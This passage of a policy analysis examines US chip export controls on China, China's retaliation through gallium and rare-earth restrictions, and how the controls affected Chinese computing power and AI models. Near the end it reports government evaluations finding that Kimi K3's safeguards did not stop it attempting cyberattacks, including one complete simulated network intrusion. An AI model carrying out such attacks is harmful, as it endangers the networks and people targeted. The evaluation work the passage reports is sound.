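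Location checks would make smuggling riskier and give investigators a list of chips to look for. They would not affect remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where its owner says it is. To enforce the November rule, officials will need to see data centres' customer records and find out who is behind the accounts, which is the identity check Khan proposed in 2021.

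## China's retaliation through raw materials and market access

China's Commerce Ministry said the remote-access rule of November 2026 violated understandings between the two countries' presidents, and threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Khan had written in January 2021 that China could retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials or penalising foreign companies, as well as by speeding up its own chip industry.

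### What Khan expected

Among raw materials, Khan was most concerned about rare earths and gallium. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use mainly in strong magnets. Fabs also need them, for example to polish wafers. Between 2015 and 2018, the United States got 80 per cent of its rare earth imports and half of its gallium imports from China.

China briefly curbed rare earth exports in 2010, and its share of world mine production then fell from 97 per cent to 71 per cent by 2018. California's Mountain Pass mine reopened in 2018 and soon accounted for 12 per cent. But Khan warned that China still processed almost all the ore, including ore from the United States.

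Khan called the gallium risk "only moderate" for four reasons. Fabs make most chips from silicon and use gallium compounds mainly for special purposes, such as defence and space. Half of American gallium imports came from countries other than China. Producers outside China were probably holding back output because of a surplus, and could therefore increase it. American tariffs on Chinese gallium already gave buyers a reason to look elsewhere.

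China could restrict foreign companies' trade through the Unreliable Entities List it had created in 2020, or bring antitrust cases against them. Khan thought drastic action unlikely because it would drive supply chains out of China and deprive the country of foreign know-how.

### What China did

China has introduced four main rounds of mineral controls since the October 2022 rule.

| Date | Chinese controls | American move beforehand |
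|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | October 2022 chip controls, ten months earlier |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | New chip and tool controls, one day earlier |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | New tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Tighter Entity List rules, nine days earlier |

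China's December 2024 ban, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed the materials on to an American buyer. The April 2025 controls applied to exports to every country, so they affected American allies too.

The October 2025 controls resembled American export law. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, far below the usual 25 per cent in the American de minimis rule. The permit requirement also covered sputtering targets, the metal pieces some deposition tools use to coat wafers.

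Another clause, much like the foreign direct product rule, covered goods that foreign companies made from Chinese rare earths using Chinese technology. The ministry would refuse nearly all exports to foreign militaries. It would review case by case any exports for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more. These limits resembled those in the American rule of October 2022.

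China suspended the clauses on foreign-made goods in November 2025, before they were due to take effect on 1 December, so it never had to show that it could trace small amounts of metal through foreign factories.

### How much the gallium ban hurt

The ban did not cause an overall shortage of gallium in the United States. Schnebele (2026) estimates in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey data sheet, that American imports more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, although the ban was in force for most of the year. American consumption hardly changed. The average import price rose from $439 to $580 a kilogram, but the year's imports still cost only about $15 million.

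Khan was therefore right about the size of the risk, but wrong about how easily other suppliers could replace China. China's direct share of American gallium imports averaged only 18 per cent between 2021 and 2024, but this probably understates American dependence on China. Canada, Japan and Germany supplied most of the rest, yet China produced 99 per cent of the world's newly extracted gallium in 2025, and Canada and Germany produced none. Those two countries must have been selling recycled gallium or metal that originally came from elsewhere, most likely China. Khan's figure of 50 per cent was probably too low for the same reason.

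Producers outside China have not expanded much either. Their plants could make about 120,000 kilograms of gallium a year, roughly six times what the United States uses, but they made only about 9,000 in 2025. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The US government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. Private investors have reason to be cautious because the market is small and China could undercut a new plant by resuming exports.

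The extra American imports were most likely Chinese gallium that kept arriving through other countries despite the threat of legal action, much as Nvidia's chips kept reaching China.

### Why rare earths gave China more power

American buyers had fewer alternatives for some of the rare earths that China restricted in April 2025. One was yttrium, which manufacturers use in ceramics, phosphors and lasers. *Yttrium* (Johnston, 2026) estimates that American imports of the metal fell by about a third in 2025. No American plant could refine it on a fully commercial scale.

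Prices are a less reliable sign of the controls' effect. The table uses figures from the yttrium data sheet and from Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*.

| Material | Under the April controls? | Price per kg, 2024 | Price per kg, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide | Yes | $6 | $9 | +42% |
| Samarium oxide | Yes | $2.01 | $2.82 | +40% |
| Gadolinium oxide | Yes | $28 | $30 | +7% |
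| Cerium oxide | No | $1.21 | $1.71 | +41% |
| Neodymium oxide | No | $56 | $73 | +30% |

(The yttrium prices are rounded, so they suggest a bigger rise than the 42 per cent that Johnston calculated.)

Prices for cerium and neodymium rose about as much as those for some of the restricted materials, so the controls cannot be the only cause of the increases. The figures are prices at the port of export, and a factory abroad that could not get a licensed shipment may have had to pay much more or stop production.

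Other countries have been slow to replace Chinese rare earths. China still mined 69 per cent of the world's supply in 2025, hardly less than in 2018. The United States has made more progress in processing. Its output of rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025, about a third of what it used. But little of that can have been yttrium, which makes up about 0.12 per cent of the rare earths in Mountain Pass ore.

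The argument that China would harm itself by retaliating is weak for raw materials, because its exporters would lose little by withholding them from the United States. American imports of rare earth compounds and metals from all countries were worth only $165 million in 2025, though this excludes rare earths inside finished goods. The five leading makers of chipmaking tools sold more than 200 times as much in China in 2024, so strict controls on those tools would cost American and allied companies billions of dollars.

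### Penalties on foreign companies

China also used several penalties that Khan had anticipated. On the day it announced the April 2025 rare earth controls, it barred 11 American organisations from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). It also banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 16 American organisations. Besides summoning Nvidia over the H20 in July, Chinese regulators opened antitrust and anti-dumping investigations of companies in the American chip supply chain.

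In autumn 2025 a dispute interrupted shipments from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, the kind that CSET's plan left China free to produce. Control over advanced chips did not prevent the resulting shortage among American and European manufacturers.

These penalties were milder than the drastic action Khan had thought unlikely. China suspended many of them within months and did not nationalise foreign chip factories, the most extreme response Khan mentioned. It still wanted foreign machines and expertise, so Khan's argument that retaliation would hurt China itself has held up better for action against companies than for restrictions on minerals.

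### The bargain of November 2025

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It would have made it harder for restricted Chinese companies to keep buying through new subsidiaries, a practice that had weakened the controls on chipmaking tools.

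China announced its rare earth rules nine days later. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, the two governments suspended both sets of rules for a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the main terms. China agreed to:

- suspend the October mineral controls worldwide;
- issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to supply American users;
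- suspend its retaliatory tariffs and suspend or remove its penalties on American companies;
- end its investigations of American chip companies and help Nexperia's shipments resume.

In return, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and its measures against Chinese shipping, and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

The Affiliates Rule was the only American export control in the published terms. The limits on chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place, and Trump separately announced his decision in December to allow H200 sales. Even so, China had used minerals to win the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which would have closed a known gap.

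Johnston reports that the April controls were still in effect in December 2025 and that China had begun giving general licences, but only to selected exporters. China could therefore still decide who received supplies, and the White House exaggerated when it said the licences meant "the de facto removal" of the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China promised to address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

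### After the meetings of autumn 2026

Between Trump and Xi's meetings in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen that November, their governments extended the truce by only two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China kept its October 2025 rare earth controls suspended until the same date, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

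The United States then issued its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony was about to expire, and letting it lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. Instead, on 24 November, China extended the suspension until 27 January. But Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China still bans exports of dual-use goods to the American military.

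Zhao Minghao, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. Whether Beijing uses it may depend on how strictly American officials enforce the new rule. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centres.

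### Replacing each other's supplies

China's minerals and the allies' chipmaking machines give the two sides different kinds of leverage. Factories use up minerals, as fabs do photoresists, so a ban can hurt as soon as stocks run low. Lithography machines last for years, but they are much harder to replace. The AI Futures Project expects that China won't make EUV machines on a commercial scale until the late 2030s, whereas several countries already have idle gallium plants.

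China therefore has the advantage in a short dispute, while the United States and its allies have it in one that lasts a decade or more, but only if they use the time to replace Chinese minerals. After 2010 other countries opened mines but left most of the processing in China, and fifteen years later China could still threaten to cut off supplies.

Defenders of the chip controls can reply that China would have this leverage anyway. It restricted rare earth exports in 2010, long before the current chip controls, and imposed its April 2025 restrictions in response to tariffs. If the United States dropped its chip controls, China would still have its mines and refineries and could use them in the next dispute.

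That reply is right about China's ability to retaliate, but chip controls can still give China a reason to retaliate. China's ban of December 2024 came one day after new American chip controls, and its October 2025 rules came soon after the American Affiliates Rule. Yet China waited ten months to restrict minerals after the much broader American rule of October 2022, and by early December 2026 it had not restricted them over remote access. China's response seems to depend on its wider relationship with the United States as well as on how severe each American rule is.

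Khan recommended that the US government help speed up construction of American rare earth refineries, but did not make secure mineral supplies a condition for imposing the controls. Without secure supplies, a future administration may again have to choose between enforcing a chip rule and keeping its own factories supplied.

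## Effects of the controls on Chinese AI

Whether the controls are worth these costs depends on how they have affected Chinese AI. They could have left China with less computing power, made its AI models weaker or reduced harmful uses of AI, and none of these effects guarantees the others. Researchers can use chip counts as evidence about computing power, but to assess models they need results from American and Chinese systems on the same tests. To assess harm, they would need to know what Chinese soldiers, police and AI developers did differently because they lacked chips, which outsiders seldom see.

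### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI based these October 2026 figures on customs records and estimates of domestic production. An earlier count in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covered only large systems that researchers could identify, gave 75 and 15 per cent. The two counts measure different things, so the lower figure for China does not prove that its share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on identified Chinese systems as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

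To add up different chips, researchers convert them into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100. For the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, the result is:

296 ÷ 1,979 = 0.15 H100-equivalents

This unit doesn't account for memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running finished models. It also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Nvidia's GB300 calculates about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but trains models eight to ten times as fast, partly because Huawei's clusters lose more time to communication delays and failures.

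Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power, implying a total of about 2 million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so they can use more computing power than China contains.

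Individual data centres differ just as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

In *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk and colleagues put China's share of world AI chip purchases at about a quarter. If China had kept that share of a limited supply, as it might have without the controls, it would now have about two and a half times as much computing power as it does. But its share would probably have fallen anyway, since American spending on AI grew so quickly after 2022. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they would have struggled to match American orders. Beijing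 has also kept out H200s that the United States was willing to sell.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), instead estimates the effect of looser controls. It calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips would more than double the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. CFR wants to keep the controls, and its assumption of three million exports looks high given Beijing's limits on imports. Even so, the controls have very likely deprived China of a lot of computing power, though neither comparison can establish how much.

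### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capabilities. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

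| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Moving programs to another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

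CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for examinations. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and then finds the values that best fit the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On the scale that CAISI uses to report ability, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of succeeding divided by its chance of failing. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 12 times as high:

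3^(460 ÷ 200) = 12.5

On DeepSeek's own tests, its model was only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with CAISI. The models were close on the mathematics and science questions, where both scored nearly full marks, and far apart on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions developers could not easily have trained on. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it committed to its tests before seeing the scores.

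The gap appeared to shrink in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 tied Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* relays a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Fedasiuk, who was by then at the American Enterprise Institute.

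On harder tests, however, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it attacked a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models ran their own code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

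*On Kimi K3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind and probably about six. That was fewer months than before, but the essay added that each month now meant a larger difference in ability because AI was improving faster. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relays a British government finding that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind on narrow hacking tasks in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both open-weight models named in that finding, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese.

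China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to about 3 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret because models that differ greatly on PortBench can be three points apart in competition mathematics.

In late November, forecasts became less favorable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could trail American ones by up to nine months, and Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. Both attribute this partly to tighter chip controls and new efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. These are forecasts, whereas measurements from mid-2026 mostly put the gap at four to eight months, close to the average since 2023.

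### Why a large gap in computing power produced a smaller gap in models

DeepSeek's early successes owed a lot to chips it could buy legally. Allen and Goldston write that a model it released in May 2024 reportedly used A100s stockpiled before the October 2022 controls. Its R1 model, which contributed to a 3.1 per cent fall in the Nasdaq in one day in January 2025, used H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. R1 was therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies could do without American chips, though it did show that a skilled team could do a lot with a modest number of slightly weakened ones.

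Part of the explanation is that AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who matches an American model eight months later needs only about 30 per cent of the original computing power:

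1 ÷ 6^(8 ÷ 12) = 0.30

If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer with a twentieth of the computing power would need about 20 months to match a given model through those gains alone (6^1.67 ≈ 20). This assumes that new methods reach everyone. Many do, through published papers and downloadable models, and engineers who cannot buy more chips have a strong reason to develop their own methods. But American companies can apply the same methods to more chips, so efficiency helps a follower stay close without giving it the lead.

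Developers can also design a model that needs less computing. A 2023 American executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, and Cunningham notes that the figure has since become common shorthand for frontier training.

Kimi K3 probably took about a quarter of that. Moonshot used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token, or fragment of text. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, but uses only 104 billion of them at a time. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six:

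6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham gives a slightly higher figure, 2.4 × 10²⁵. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for another Chinese model. If the estimate is about right, a company can get close to the frontier with a final training run much smaller than people usually associate with frontier models.

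Chinese developers also train models on answers from American ones, a technique called distillation. They put large numbers of questions to a stronger model and train their own to imitate its answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and finds that organisations are using increasingly sophisticated versions of the technique. Chip controls do not stop distillation, because the answers travel over the internet. *On Kimi K3* calls Moonshot's model "somewhat distilled" and suggests that it may do better on tests than in practical use. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, it is more useful for following the leading developers than for overtaking them.

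Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes the computing power used in the first, largest stage of training as an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, and distillation is one reason. CSET's case treated limits on computing power as limits on AI. The record since 2022 suggests that the two are linked, but only loosely.

### Where the shortage hurts

Defenders of the controls reply that a finished model's test scores don't reflect most of the benefits of computing power. Companies that don't have enough of it have to limit customers' use, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models, as CNAS found among American developers in 2026.

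The controls probably limit experiments most. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model. The rest is used to test designs and data, train smaller versions and refine the result. A cluster of 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips might need about 49 days for a run the size of Kimi K3's, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s might need about five. A company with the Nvidia chips could make several large attempts, and learn from its mistakes, before a company with the Huawei chips had finished one.

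Chinese hardware can nevertheless be used to train AI models. In June 2026 Meituan, a food delivery and services company, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible, but ranks the model well below the leading systems and thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

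DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributed China's differences with the US in talent, models and applications to a shortage of computing power, according to minutes of a 2026 investor meeting reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. It estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their computing power. The largest American models reportedly used about 800 billion parameters at a time, and Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

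Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang, which makes those reports more believable. But a founder raising money for chips has a reason to stress how badly the company needs chips.

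Other remarks attributed to Liang, however, suggest that some constraints on Chinese AI would remain even with more chips. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation, he says that exploratory research needs very few chips, and that the later stages of training depend mainly on expert-labelled data, which takes time to produce however many chips a company has. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling. He also complains that too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model, which spreads the country's resources thinly.

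The evidence on users is mixed. Access to Kimi K3 was patchy at launch, and Tao quotes an analyst who said Chinese companies would have to revise their plans for running models after Nvidia stopped shipping H200s. But more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers need 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that its reported 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly supply them. At least for DeepSeek, chips for serving current customers do not seem to be the tightest limit.

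AI agents could change that, because an agent may run for hours on one job. In the simulated network attack, UK AISI and CAISI let a model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Cunningham thinks 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's larger model, which about 31,000 to 48,000 jobs of that size would use up. A country with seven times the computing power can run many more agents, including agents that do AI research. This is a good reason to expect the shortage to matter more in future, but there is little public evidence yet that Chinese companies have given up projects because they could not run enough agents.

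### Military use, surveillance and safety

Khan wanted control over chips to serve as leverage against military AI, human-rights abuses and unsafe development. This would require American officials to know what Chinese organisations were doing with their chips, which ChinaTalk argues is impossible without identity checks on customers or a similar measure.

In 2019 BIS restricted exports to the facial-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii by adding them to the Entity List over their part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The chip controls, however, target the computing power used to train large language models, and facial recognition needs far less. There is no good public evidence that the controls have forced Chinese police to do less surveillance.

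The controls may also delay the Chinese military's access to AI. Chinese military units kept asking for restricted Nvidia chips, and they can also adopt civilian models. If the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best American one, the military may get a given capability several months later than it otherwise would. That delay could matter in a fast-moving competition, but it does not change how the military uses AI.

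AI safety has played almost no part in decisions about Chinese buyers. The published terms for H200 sales exclude military users and, as IFP points out, protect American customers' supply, but they do not require Chinese developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or build in safeguards.

Such conditions might have been useful in a case like Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack on the simulated network. They published these findings on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release the model for anyone to download. Their assessment did not propose changing Moonshot's access to chips.

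By then the United States had little remaining leverage over Moonshot. It had already banned sales of its best chips to China, and the Chinese government was keeping out most of the H200s that the United States would allow. The remote-access rule of November 2026 may restore some leverage, because BIS could ask about a Chinese customer's safety tests before licensing a foreign data centre to serve that customer.
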